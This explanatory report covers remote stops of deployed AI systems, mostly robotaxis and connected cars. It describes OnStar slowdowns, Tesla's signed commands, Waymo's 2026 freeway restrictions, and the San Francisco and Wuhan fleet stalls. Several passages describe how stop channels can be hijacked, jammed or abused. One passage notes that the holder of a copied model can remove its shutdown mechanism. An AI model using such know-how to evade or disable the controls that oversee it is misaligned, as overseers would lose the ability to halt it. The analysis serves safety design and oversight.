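# Remote shutdown of deployed AI as a safety control and a point of attack

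## How a remote stop works

A remote stop is a command, sent from a distance, that halts a machine or an AI system already in use, or keeps it from starting. General Motors has sold one for stolen cars since the 2009 model year, and California now requires driverless taxi companies to have staff available who can immobilise a car remotely. A remote stop lets someone halt a machine that is doing something dangerous when nobody is near it. But anyone who gains access to the command can also halt machines that should be running, and where one channel serves a whole fleet, one bad command can halt all of it.

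An override is a remote command that changes what a system does, and a stop is an override that halts it. Every override has to travel along a command path, which is everything between the person who gives the command and the part that carries it out: accounts, servers, network, receiver and controller.

### From the police to the engine

OnStar, GM's connected-car service, is a good example of how a command travels along that path, because GM's patents, repair manuals and customer pages together describe nearly every stage.

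OnStar's *Where Do You Think You're Going, Car Thieves?* describes how the company remotely stops stolen cars for customers in the Middle East. The owner reports the theft to the police and gives OnStar the report number. An OnStar employee then asks the police to confirm that they are treating the car as stolen, and from then on acts only on their instructions. Usually the employee sends a signal that prevents the car from starting the next time someone tries. The employee can also slow a moving car, but only if the police request it and confirm that they have it in sight. If there is any doubt, the employee flashes the car's lights and the officers confirm that they see the flash. The employee sends the command to slow the car only after the officers confirm that conditions are safe.

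Those checks are all human ones. McGarry, Jdanov and colleagues (2009), in *Vehicle Slowdown Control via Short Range Wireless Communication*, a GM patent application, add two that rely on the call centre's records: whether the owner has agreed to the slowdown service, and whether the licence plate leads to a vehicle identification number that the centre has on file. (A patent application describes a design, and the cars GM built may differ in detail.)

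Tesla automates the checking, at least for commands from outside apps. Tesla's *vehicle command*, the guide to its command software, describes two steps. Tesla's servers forward a message only if the app has a valid token, a digital pass that the user has granted it. The car then uses a stored public key to verify the sender's signature, a number that only the holder of the matching secret key can compute, and executes the command only if the signature is valid. An intruder with a stolen token but no matching secret key can therefore get a message to the car, but the car will not execute it. Model S and X cars from before 2021 do not support the signature check, so they rely on the server for protection.

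The command travels from the call centre over the ordinary telephone network to a mobile operator, whose nearest tower sends it to the car by radio. The carmaker does not run this part of the route. Bitsikas, Veara and Ranganathan (2025), in *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars*, tested the connection on Tesla's Model 3 and Cybertruck and found that a rogue base station could hijack it, and that service could degrade without any visible sign. If the car checks signatures, hijacking the connection alone does not let an attacker send a command that the car will execute. But a genuine command cannot arrive if the connection is lost.

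The car receives remote commands through its telematics unit, a small computer with its own mobile modem. The unit connects to the vehicle bus, the shared wiring that carries messages between the car's controllers. In the design that McGarry and colleagues describe, the call centre can set or clear a flag in the unit according to the owner's wishes. If the flag is set, the unit passes a slowdown command to the powertrain control module, the computer that controls the engine.

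GM's repair instructions, reposted in Operation CHARM's *Antitheft and Alarm Systems*, describe the last stage. On a valid request, the engine controller cuts torque until the car slows to the requested speed, and the display shows a message about reduced engine power. The steering and brakes still work, according to Pursuit Response, a website about police pursuits, so the driver can pull over. The controller stores no fault code, so the car's fault memory would hold no trace of the stop, and anyone investigating a disputed stop would probably depend on the call centre's records.

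The advisor tells the police whether the slowdown worked. Once the police have recovered the car, they or the owner can ask OnStar to restore the ignition, again by remote signal. The restart needs the whole path to work a second time, and the signal may not reach a car that a thief has left in an underground garage.

### Kinds of stop

The mildest kind of remote stop blocks the next start. Douglass and Oesterling (2004) explain in *Disabling vehicle with in-vehicle telematics unit*, an earlier GM application, that disabling a car at once, at high speed or on a complicated road, may cause "unpredictable vehicle handling". Their telematics unit therefore stores the instruction, and if someone is driving, the car carries on as normal. At the next attempt to start it, the unit sends a disable command to the powertrain controller and the engine fails to start. The call centre needs no further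 contact once the unit has received the instruction, so blocking the signal afterwards doesn't help a thief.

Douglass and Oesterling call this a "virtual kill switch" and describe uses beyond theft. They say possible triggers include a mileage limit, a time limit and a change of location, and that manufacturers, dealers, owners and call centres could all set them. A device for recovering stolen cars is technically nearly the same as one that a dealer could use on a customer.

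GM's *About OnStar Stolen Vehicle Assistance* still lists slowing a moving car as a separate function from blocking the ignition. When a car is slowed this way, the driver still chooses where it stops. Halting a driverless car is harder because nobody aboard can steer it to the kerb, so the automated driving system has to do it. The aim is a safe state, which the rules for automated vehicles call the minimal risk condition. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 rules, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash.

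Switching off the driving software is not a safe way to stop a car. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes an October 2021 crash involving a test car from the robotaxi company Pony.ai. The car's diagnostic software misread a tiny rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location, and the driving system shut down. The car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

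An order can also keep a fleet out of an area without shutting it down. California calls this a geofencing directive. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, an emergency official marks out an area and sends the order to the company, which has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. That limit doesn't cover the time the cars then take to clear the area. Cars already inside must leave and no more may enter, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

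### Updates that can act as stops

The remaining kind of command changes the vehicle's software. Tesla's *Vehicle Commands*, the company's published list for app developers, includes scheduling an over-the-air update (new software that reaches the car through a network) alongside locking the doors and honking the horn. No command on the list halts a moving car, but the list does include a speed limit and a four-digit code that somebody must enter before the car will drive. The code acts as a start block for anyone who does not know it.

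Someone who controls a vehicle's software updates could stop it even if it has none of these functions. Software controls the motor and battery in a modern vehicle, so whoever can replace that software can install a version that keeps the motor from turning. A faulty update could do the same by accident. Such a stop may also last longer than an ordinary one, because a bad update can disable the receiver needed to accept the repair.

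How exposed a vehicle is depends on which controllers the updates can reach and who must approve them. Both points are disputed for the Chinese-made Yutong buses that the Norwegian operator Ruter tested in 2025. *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reports Ruter's conclusion that the maker could disable the buses through its access to battery and power supply. It also reports Yutong's reply that updates have no physical connection to propulsion and need the operator's approval.

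### Assistants, drivers and buttons

People who work with driverless cars remotely do much more than stop them, and the rules divide their work into two roles. *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, describes this division as one of the most difficult issues in revising the body's standard. It gives the example of a double-parked vehicle blocking a driverless car's lane. A remote driver could steer the car around it. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE's magazine, describes the alternative, remote assistance, in which the person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium, likewise limits assistance to guidance "without direct control of the vehicle".

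A stop command fits this division badly, because it involves no steering yet is hardly advice. California requires both remote assistants and remote drivers to be able to immobilise the car and bring it to a controlled stop in its current path. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance and includes them in remote driving when they are made from beyond line of sight. French law has a broader category, remote intervention, which covers deactivating the system altogether, according to DGITM (2024), a directorate of the transport ministry.

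Whether someone is classed as a remote assistant or a remote driver affects whether they may operate the stop. In California, a remote assistant needs training and a valid driving licence. A remote driver must also have held the licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured anyone. A regulator who adopted the British wording might unintentionally classify everyone with an emergency stop on their screen as a driver.

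A stop on the machine itself needs no network. If a driverless car has an on-board override, the California statute requires the company to let police and firefighters use it to immobilise or move the car. Somebody has to walk up to the car, and the control works only on that car. This is slow in an emergency, but it prevents an attacker in another country from using the control against a fleet. People can still interfere with cars in person, as activists did in 2023 when they immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

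### Wrongful stops and failed stops

A remote stop can go wrong in two ways. A wrongful stop is one that should not have happened. A failed stop is a justified one that nobody orders, that does not arrive, or that does not work. Hills, tall buildings, tunnels, weather, crash damage, network congestion and jamming, all listed in OnStar's conditions of service, can cause failed stops.

Wrongful stops worried security specialists before GM's slowdown service began. Schneier, in *OnStar to Stop Cars Remotely*, was not sure the service was "a good idea". Wrongful stops result from hijacking, abuse or accident. In a hijacking, an outsider gains control of part of the command path. In abuse, someone authorized to order a stop misuses that power. In an accident, nobody intends harm.

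Some real cases fall between abuse and hijacking. *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (Schneier, 2010) discusses a man who disabled cars remotely with a password he had kept. He resembles an abuser because he didn't break into anything, but he also resembles a hijacker because he no longer had any right to the access. In either case, the designer's remedy is to cancel people's access when their authority ends.

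In the largest accident on the Californian record, robotaxis stopped without a command from anyone. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and cars run by Waymo, the largest operator in the state, stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. The process for people outside the company to get the cars moving again failed. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes.

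Measures that prevent wrongful stops tend to make justified stops more likely to fail, and vice versa. Each confirmation in OnStar's procedure protects innocent drivers but can also hold up a justified stop. McGarry and colleagues complain that the pursuing officer cannot send the command and may have to relay the request through a dispatcher to the call centre. They propose a short-range radio link from the police car straight to the target vehicle, and in one version an access code replaces the call centre. This removes several points of failure, but it also lets every equipped police car stop vehicles, with a code as the main safeguard against anyone else who builds a similar transmitter.

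### Vehicles as evidence about AI

Robotaxis are deployed AI systems, so lessons from them apply directly to other robotaxis. For other kinds of AI models, the evidence from vehicles is indirect, but there is a lot of it. Yutong has about 110,000 buses in some 130 countries, and Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Some of the systems have been in service for well over a decade. Part of the record is public. California now requires companies to report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a live traffic lane, including how long it stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars of the same make were stuck at the same time.

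However, the long record and the evidence on large fleets come from different systems. GM reported five to seven slowdowns a month in *OnStar celebrates five years of stolen vehicle slowdowns* (2013). Each involved a single car, with an advisor on the line and an officer watching the car, so they are very little evidence of what happens when thousands of machines are halted at once. The San Francisco blackout is better evidence of that, but it covers only one night in one city.

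The comparison between cars and AI models also has limits. Stopping a moving car is dangerous because of its momentum. Halting a program doesn't carry that danger, though it may harm whatever depends on the program. The more serious difference is that a model can be copied. A car is a single object in one place with its own receiver, but anyone with suitable computers and a copy of a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it. When a model is hosted, meaning that the provider runs it and users reach it over a network, the provider can cut off service at its own machines. But it can't send commands to a copy on someone else's computers unless somebody has built in a way to do so, which the new holder may be able to remove.

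## Estimating what a remote stop prevents

The benefit of a remote stop is the harm that would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that directly, but a designer can estimate it by listing the dangerous events a fleet is likely to have in a year and working out how many of them a stop would help with. For a stop to help, somebody has to order it in time, the command has to arrive, the machine has to carry it out, and stopping has to leave people safer than carrying on. The estimate multiplies the number of events by a fraction for each of these:

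harm avoided = events × ordered in time × arrives × works × share of harm removed

Each fraction applies only to the events that remain after the previous one. For example, suppose a fleet of robotaxis has 200 dangerous events a year (all the numbers in this example are made up). Most of the events are over within seconds, so someone orders a stop in time in only 20% of the 200, or 40. The command reaches the car in 95% of those, or 38, and the car carries it out in 90% of those, or about 34. Stopping removes half of the expected harm on average, since another driver may run into a car stopped in a live lane. The remote stop therefore prevents as much harm as about 17 of the 200 events would have caused. If one event in 50 injures somebody, that is roughly one injury avoided every three years.

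With these numbers, making both the network and the car perfectly reliable would raise the total from 17 to 20. Ordering the stop soon enough in 40% of events would instead raise it to 34. A company in this position would do better to hire more people to watch the cars than to pay for a second mobile network.

The fractions are hard to measure accurately. In a test on an ordinary day, the command may arrive 95% of the time, but a storm that floods the roads can also bring down the mobile network, so the stop may be least reliable when it is most needed. Calculating separately for each kind of event also helps, because a skid is over before anyone at a distance can react, while a car stuck at a flooded junction may sit there for hours.

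The calculation is different for a fault that all the cars share, because one order can prevent every later event of the same kind. The number prevented depends on how often the events happen and how many days before the repair the order is given. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fault causes two events a week and the repair takes six weeks. Restricting the fleet on the first day prevents about 12 events, and restricting it after three weeks prevents about six.

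### Slowing stolen cars

GM's stolen-vehicle slowdown gradually brings one car at a time down to idle speed, according to OnStar's *Stolen Vehicle Assistance*. *OnStar celebrates five years of stolen vehicle slowdowns* reports that GM counted nearly 250 slowdowns in the first five years. That averages about four a month. By 2013 the company was quoting five to seven a month, which suggests that use was growing. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, links that figure to police forces becoming familiar with the service.

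Slowdowns are a small part of OnStar's work on stolen cars. Torque News' *OnStar 439 million connections and still counting* lists 59,000 "Stolen Vehicle Assistances", or about 240 for every slowdown. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because OnStar has helped to recover stolen cars since 1996 and began slowing them much later. But even if only a tenth of the assistances fell within the first five years of slowdowns, there would be more than 20 for each slowdown. In most thefts, it seems, OnStar either did not need to slow the car or could not. The 59,000 also counts assistances rather than recoveries, so it doesn't show how many owners got their cars back.

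Police typically ask for a slowdown when they are already in pursuit, so many of GM's 250 slowdowns cut short a chase that had already begun. The figure is therefore not a count of avoided chases, although Automotive Fleet describes the slowdown as a way to avoid a high-speed chase. Without the slowdown, some of those drivers would have given up within a minute, while others might have killed someone.

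All of these usage figures come from GM, which sells the service. They cover only the times it worked and leave out requests that came too late, cars that had lost their signal and attempts after which the thief still got away, so they can't be used to calculate any of the fractions in the estimate. OnStar's page also cites the more than 932,000 vehicle thefts reported in the United States in 2021, which is the wrong starting number. A slowdown can only help when the car has the equipment, is moving and has police behind it, and far fewer thefts meet those conditions.

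In a story OnStar published in Canada, thieves in a stolen SUV drove off when they saw the police, who approved a slowdown before the SUV could turn into a residential area. The driver jumped out as it slowed to a roll, and the police caught him immediately. The slowdown probably prevented a chase through those streets, though the driver could have been hurt jumping from a moving car. A proper test would compare the number of crashes and injuries in police chases of OnStar cars with the number in chases of similar cars without the service. Together, GM and the police presumably hold most of the records needed.

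### Taking a fleet off the freeway

Waymo's restrictions on its robotaxis in 2026 covered whole fleets, and many of the dates are public. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In six separate events in April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, records that the company's Field Safety Committee met on 19 May and restricted freeway driving. New software had reached every driverless car by 29 June.

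Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, according to the filing. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) dates the return of freeway rides to late July. The dates may differ because the company first drove without public riders.

In the autumn the cars began entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed work zone on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car briefly drove onto the shoulder of Interstate 280 as it tried to overtake highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The company updated its software that same day to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins,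 2026). On 9 November, three more cars drove into lanes that road crews had closed with cones.

The California DMV then barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state from 11 November, for both testing and rides, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that by the time the order became public on 17 November, Waymo had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets to "evaluate our performance". The company had offered freeway driving in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its cars kept running on ordinary streets, where the company says they make more than half a million trips a week.

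On 19 November Waymo filed a recall for the closed-lane fault. It covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Waymo had no finished repair, so the interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The DMV's ban also has no end date. Before it can be lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

On 18 November, Waymo paused its entire Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. as a storm flooded streets. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a register that relies on press reports, adds that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. Even so, two cars got stuck in San Francisco, one blocking a flooded junction and the other broken down elsewhere. A pause keeps more cars out of floodwater but doesn't help a car that has already stalled.

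Waymo had restricted its fleet over floods before. On 20 April, an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and continued at reduced speed. According to another Waymo filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company changed its weather controls and the cars' maps that day to bar all 3,791 affected cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads.

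The delays between the first event and the restriction varied a great deal:

| Events in 2026 | First event | Restriction | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction zones, Phoenix | 11 April | 20 April or later | at least 9 days |
| Flooded fast road | 20 April | 20 April | same day |
| Construction zones, Bay Area | 18 May | 19 May | 1 day |
| Closed freeway lanes, California ban | 1 October or later | 11 November | up to 41 days |
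| Closed freeway lanes, pause in other markets | 1 October or later | by 17 November | up to 47 days |
| Flooded streets, Bay Area | 18 November | 18 November, about 11 a.m. | same day |

In April, applying a restriction to thousands of cars took less than a day. In the slower cases, the rest of the delay probably came from noticing a pattern and deciding how to respond. A pattern is harder to notice in eight incidents spread over five weeks than in seven cars entering closed lanes on one day. In May, Waymo took its cars off the freeway within a day, but on 6 November it relied on a software update instead, and the DMV imposed the halt five days later. If Waymo had halted freeway driving on 6 November, the three entries on 9 November would not have happened.

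### Injuries avoided

The dates show that a company can restrict a whole fleet within a day. The number of injuries the restrictions prevented is much less certain. There were 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, or about two a week. If they had continued at that rate, a month off the freeway would have prevented about eight incidents.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of the 11 incidents, but so few incidents are weak evidence of safety. If each had the same chance of injuring someone, that chance could be as high as 24% and still leave about a 1-in-20 chance of no injuries in all 11. Avoiding eight incidents could therefore prevent anywhere from zero to nearly two injuries on average. This range assumes that the incidents were independent, which is doubtful when three cars drive into closed lanes on the same day. The worst outcome, a car hitting a road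 crew at speed, may also be so rare that 11 incidents provide almost no evidence of how likely it is.

The estimate also has to allow for how passengers travel instead. Rivers reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If anything like that holds on freeways, a ban that sends riders back to human drivers could cause more injuries than the closed lanes would have. But the figure comes from Waymo itself and describes its cars in general. Some riders will also have taken a slower Waymo along ordinary streets. Nobody can tell whether the ban reduced injuries overall unless they know how riders made those trips.

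### Local stops, recalls and restricted areas

A remote stop should get credit only for preventing harm that a simpler control would not have prevented. If a button in the car would have dealt with 12 of the 17 events in the invented example, the remote stop gets credit for the other five.

A button on the car would have been of little use to construction workers at the closed lanes, because they can't reach the controls of a car driving past at speed. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, who said the car "started freaking out" as it approached a merge. A car at 60 mph covers about 800 metres in 30 seconds, so a remote stop for that one car would probably have needed somebody to be watching it already. A button for the passenger might have been quicker, although stopping in the middle of a work site is also dangerous. A local control looks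 more useful at a flooded junction, because a firefighter standing beside the car could move it, if it still ran, without waiting for the company.

A recall, the formal process in which a manufacturer reports and remedies a safety defect, is slower. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually new software. In April, Waymo restricted its cars four days before it decided on the flood recall. In May, it restricted them 20 days before deciding on a recall and about four weeks before the new software began to reach the cars. Waymo filed an earlier recall on 10 December 2025 for cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Every affected car already had the new software by then, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

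New software may also fail to fix the problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is now investigating whether the school-bus update worked, and that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. The closed-lane fault returned a few months after the summer's update. By contrast, keeping cars off freeways prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes, whatever is wrong with their software. Still, some faults don't seem to need a restriction. Waymo's other November recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and then had its view of the officer briefly blocked. The company completed that update on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

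In November, California and Waymo restricted where the cars could drive, closing freeways to them but leaving other streets open. This dealt with the closed lanes as completely as halting the fleet would have, and the company could keep carrying passengers. A smaller restricted area would have disrupted riders less, but it works only if the company knows where the closures are. After the May incidents, Waymo introduced measures to identify planned construction zones in advance, but its cars still drove into closed lanes in the autumn. Flooding raises the same difficulty, since a map of flood-prone roads won't include every street that a severe storm floods. That is a reason to pause the service across a whole region, preferably before the first car stalls.

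For faults like these, being able to bar a fleet from a region or a type of road within hours would provide most of the benefit. Halting every car at once adds to that benefit only when the fault could appear on any road, as it could after a bad update.

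## Choosing what happens when a machine is stopped or loses contact

A fleet barred from freeways can still drive on other streets, but in a full halt every car has to stop somewhere, and whoever specifies the halt has to choose where. The same choice arises without a stop order when a car loses its connection, or asks a remote assistant for help and gets no reply. Nobody can then choose for the car remotely, so the designer has to decide beforehand what it will do and store that decision in the car.

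Large numbers of robotaxis stopped in traffic in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026. Neither case is known to have involved an attacker or an order to halt. In San Francisco, and probably in Wuhan too, the cars stopped because their designers had chosen that response for when the software was uncertain or lost contact.

### When standing still is dangerous

California's definition of the safe state doesn't limit the crash risk that may remain once a car has stopped, so a car parked in a side street and a car halted in the middle lane of an expressway could arguably both qualify. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith wants SAE's standard for driving automation to set a limit. He bases his argument on the standard's distinction between a level 4 car, which must reach a safe state on its own, and a level 3 car, which may rely on a person to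 take over. If a car pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help, in a way that a human driver would not, Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better label. That label is awkward for a driverless taxi, which has nobody in the driver's seat to take over.

The danger of a stopped car depends on the road and on how many cars stop together. Other drivers can go round it on a quiet street, but on an expressway they may hit it from behind, and its passengers can't safely get out. A San Francisco resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his home during the blackout, and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports that industry analysts suggested the cars had activated a "safe stop" mechanism whose design may not have allowed for the effect on traffic of a large-scale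 failure. Engineers could miss that problem if they tested the mechanism only on single cars.

### Four ways to respond

A car that can't keep driving normally has roughly four options, which differ in what they need on board once the car loses its network connection.

| Response | Needed on board | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop in lane | Brakes and hazard lights | Rear-end collisions, blocked traffic, passengers stuck among moving cars |
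| Pull over | Steering, sensors and a way to recognise a suitable place to stop | Changing lanes with a fault, or finding no free space |
| Finish the trip | Stored map and route, full driving ability, and rules for decisions that normally go to a remote assistant | Meeting a situation that the stored rules don't cover |
| Continue with reduced abilities | A check of what still works, and stored limits on speed, roads and time | Limits that don't match the fault, or a slow car in fast traffic |

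Stopping in lane requires the least from a car, so it has to remain available as a last resort. A car whose sensors have failed can't safely do anything else. Stopping in lane is also the right response when moving at all would hurt someone. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-car company, hit a pedestrian and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet (Gioino, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, 2026).

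In most other situations, pulling over is better than stopping in lane, if there is room. An elevated road may have no shoulder, and when many cars pull over at once, the first ones take the free kerb space. A car could combine two responses by driving slowly to the next exit and parking there.

The best response also depends on why the car has to stop. If it has lost only its network connection, its cameras, steering and driving software may still work properly, and finishing the trip could be safest for the passenger. If someone has ordered a halt because the driving software is faulty, finishing the trip means relying on that software. A fleet operator therefore needs at least two commands, one to halt at once and one to park at the next suitable place. California's requirement that remote staff be able to stop a car in its current path covers only the immediate halt. During the blackout,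 Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then called the cars back to their depots in waves.

The designer also has to decide how long a car should wait for an answer. A car that waits indefinitely at a junction has in practice stopped in lane. If the limit is very short, the car would go ahead without advice in situations where its software had requested it. A middle course is to switch, after perhaps 30 seconds, to an action that doesn't depend on the answer. For example, a car that can't establish whether it is safe to cross a junction might still be able to turn right and park.

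If a car halts in its lane whenever it loses contact, anyone who can jam the signal can stop it without sending a command.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But sometimes a car sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to cross, and waited at the junction for the answer.

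Waymo (2026) describes the power outage in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began returning cars to the depot because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests began to far exceed their usual number, and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

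Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, gave a different account of the early hours. She told a hearing in March that her staff "almost immediately started experiencing issues" with the cars, The Voice of San Francisco reports. If she is right, Waymo had hours of warning rather than one. A list of the stops by time of day would help settle this, but the filing gives only a total.

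Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars that spent some time in the blacked-out area made 1,593 stops, or nearly two per car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, described this as "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but the figure counts stops, so the same car can appear several times. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo points out that the total includes waits caused by congestion and other drivers, so it overstates the trouble at dark signals. But it doesn't measure how long the cars were stopped, and at the hearing the company declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

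At least three stopped Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie told reporters he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately. He reached the company quickly, while the city's dispatchers were waiting on hold.

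At first, outside experts suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile network and with it the cars' link to the assistants. Smith considered that possibility, but he also suggested that Waymo might have a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when too many came in. Waymo's later account of a backlog fits the second explanation better, because many of the cars must still have had a connection for their requests to reach the assistants and pile up.

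Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the road. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Axios that the problem was foreseeable, because California "loses power all the time".

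Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. At the March hearing, its representatives said that the utility's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic, and that the company had not immediately cancelled trips and paused service because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. That is a good reason to let passengers finish their trips in a blackout, but Waymo could still have refused new ones.

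### How a backlog can stop half a fleet

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the trouble can arrive so suddenly. Suppose 800 cars are on the road, each asks for help once per 10 minutes of driving, and 40 staff each answer one request a minute. With every car moving, 80 requests come in each minute, twice as many as the staff can answer, and cars start to accumulate at junctions. But a waiting car sends no new requests, so the flow of requests falls as more cars stop. If B cars are standing still, the remaining 800 − B cars send (800 − B)/10 requests a minute. The queue settles when that matches the 40 answers a minute:

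(800 − B)/10 = 40, so B = 400

Half the fleet is then standing still at any moment. The staff release 40 cars a minute, so each car waits 10 minutes for its answer, drives for about 10 minutes and stops again. The queue builds quickly, with more than 250 cars standing after 10 minutes and about 380 after half an hour.

Now suppose each car requests help only once per 20 minutes of driving. If the requests arrive evenly, the same 40 people can just keep up, and fewer than 40 cars are standing at any time, each for the minute it takes to get an answer. Doubling the rate of requests therefore multiplies the number of standing cars by about ten. A company's fleet could cope with a blackout all afternoon, as Waymo says its fleet did, with little sign of how close the assistants were to their limit.

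In this example, the company can clear the queue by doubling the staff to 80, changing the software so that each car sends half as many requests, or parking 400 cars at the kerb so that the other 400 send only 40 requests a minute. Parking them would leave just as many cars standing still, but out of the traffic. This supports Koopman's view that Waymo should have suspended service sooner. Suspending early is also easier, because a car already stuck at a junction can't drive to a parking space until somebody answers its request.

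Real streets are less orderly than the calculation assumes. Smith noticed in pictures from the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a blocked car doesn't free it until the car in front moves, so the order of the answers matters as well as their number. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco, but the company declined to give the supervisors the ratio of remote operators to cars. Without that ratio, nobody outside Waymo can say how large a surge of requests it could handle.

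Waymo has since made changes that correspond to parts of the calculation. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests about dark signals. An internal alert goes off when such requests suddenly increase, so the company can react sooner. At the hearing, Waymo also described a triage system for operational problems and more training for the people who answer its emergency hotline.

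These changes make another blackout less likely to cause the same jam. They help less when cars meet a different problem at every junction, such as after an earthquake that leaves debris on the roads, because a car could still need an assistant's answer about each obstacle. Koopman wants regulators to demand "some sort of proof" that companies can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for its rulemaking to address, which is hard to reconcile with a 40-minute delay to an ambulance.

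### The Wuhan outage

The Chinese technology company Baidu had hundreds of Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan in early 2026. On the evening of 31 March, many of them stopped in the middle of the road. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin Global, *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). A traffic officer said the failure had affected at least 100 cars (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026).

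Some of the cars stopped on fast roads. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, passenger Lu Guanggu says his car halted abruptly on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road. The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody at customer service answered. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Lu could open the doors, but he stayed inside because traffic was rushing past. His journey, normally about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

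Passengers who pressed the emergency button got very different responses. One reached an agent within about 15 seconds, according to an account in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The car's screen had told this passenger to stay inside with the seat belt fastened and expect staff in five minutes. Ten minutes later nobody had come, and the agent allowed the passenger to get out. Another passenger pressed the button several times, but the system cut off every call, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That passenger then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. Telling passengers to stay in the car makes sense if help is close. If they are on an expressway and no help is coming, they have to choose between staying in a car that others may hit and walking through traffic.

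Police said nobody was injured, although videos showed that other vehicles had run into the back of some of the cars.

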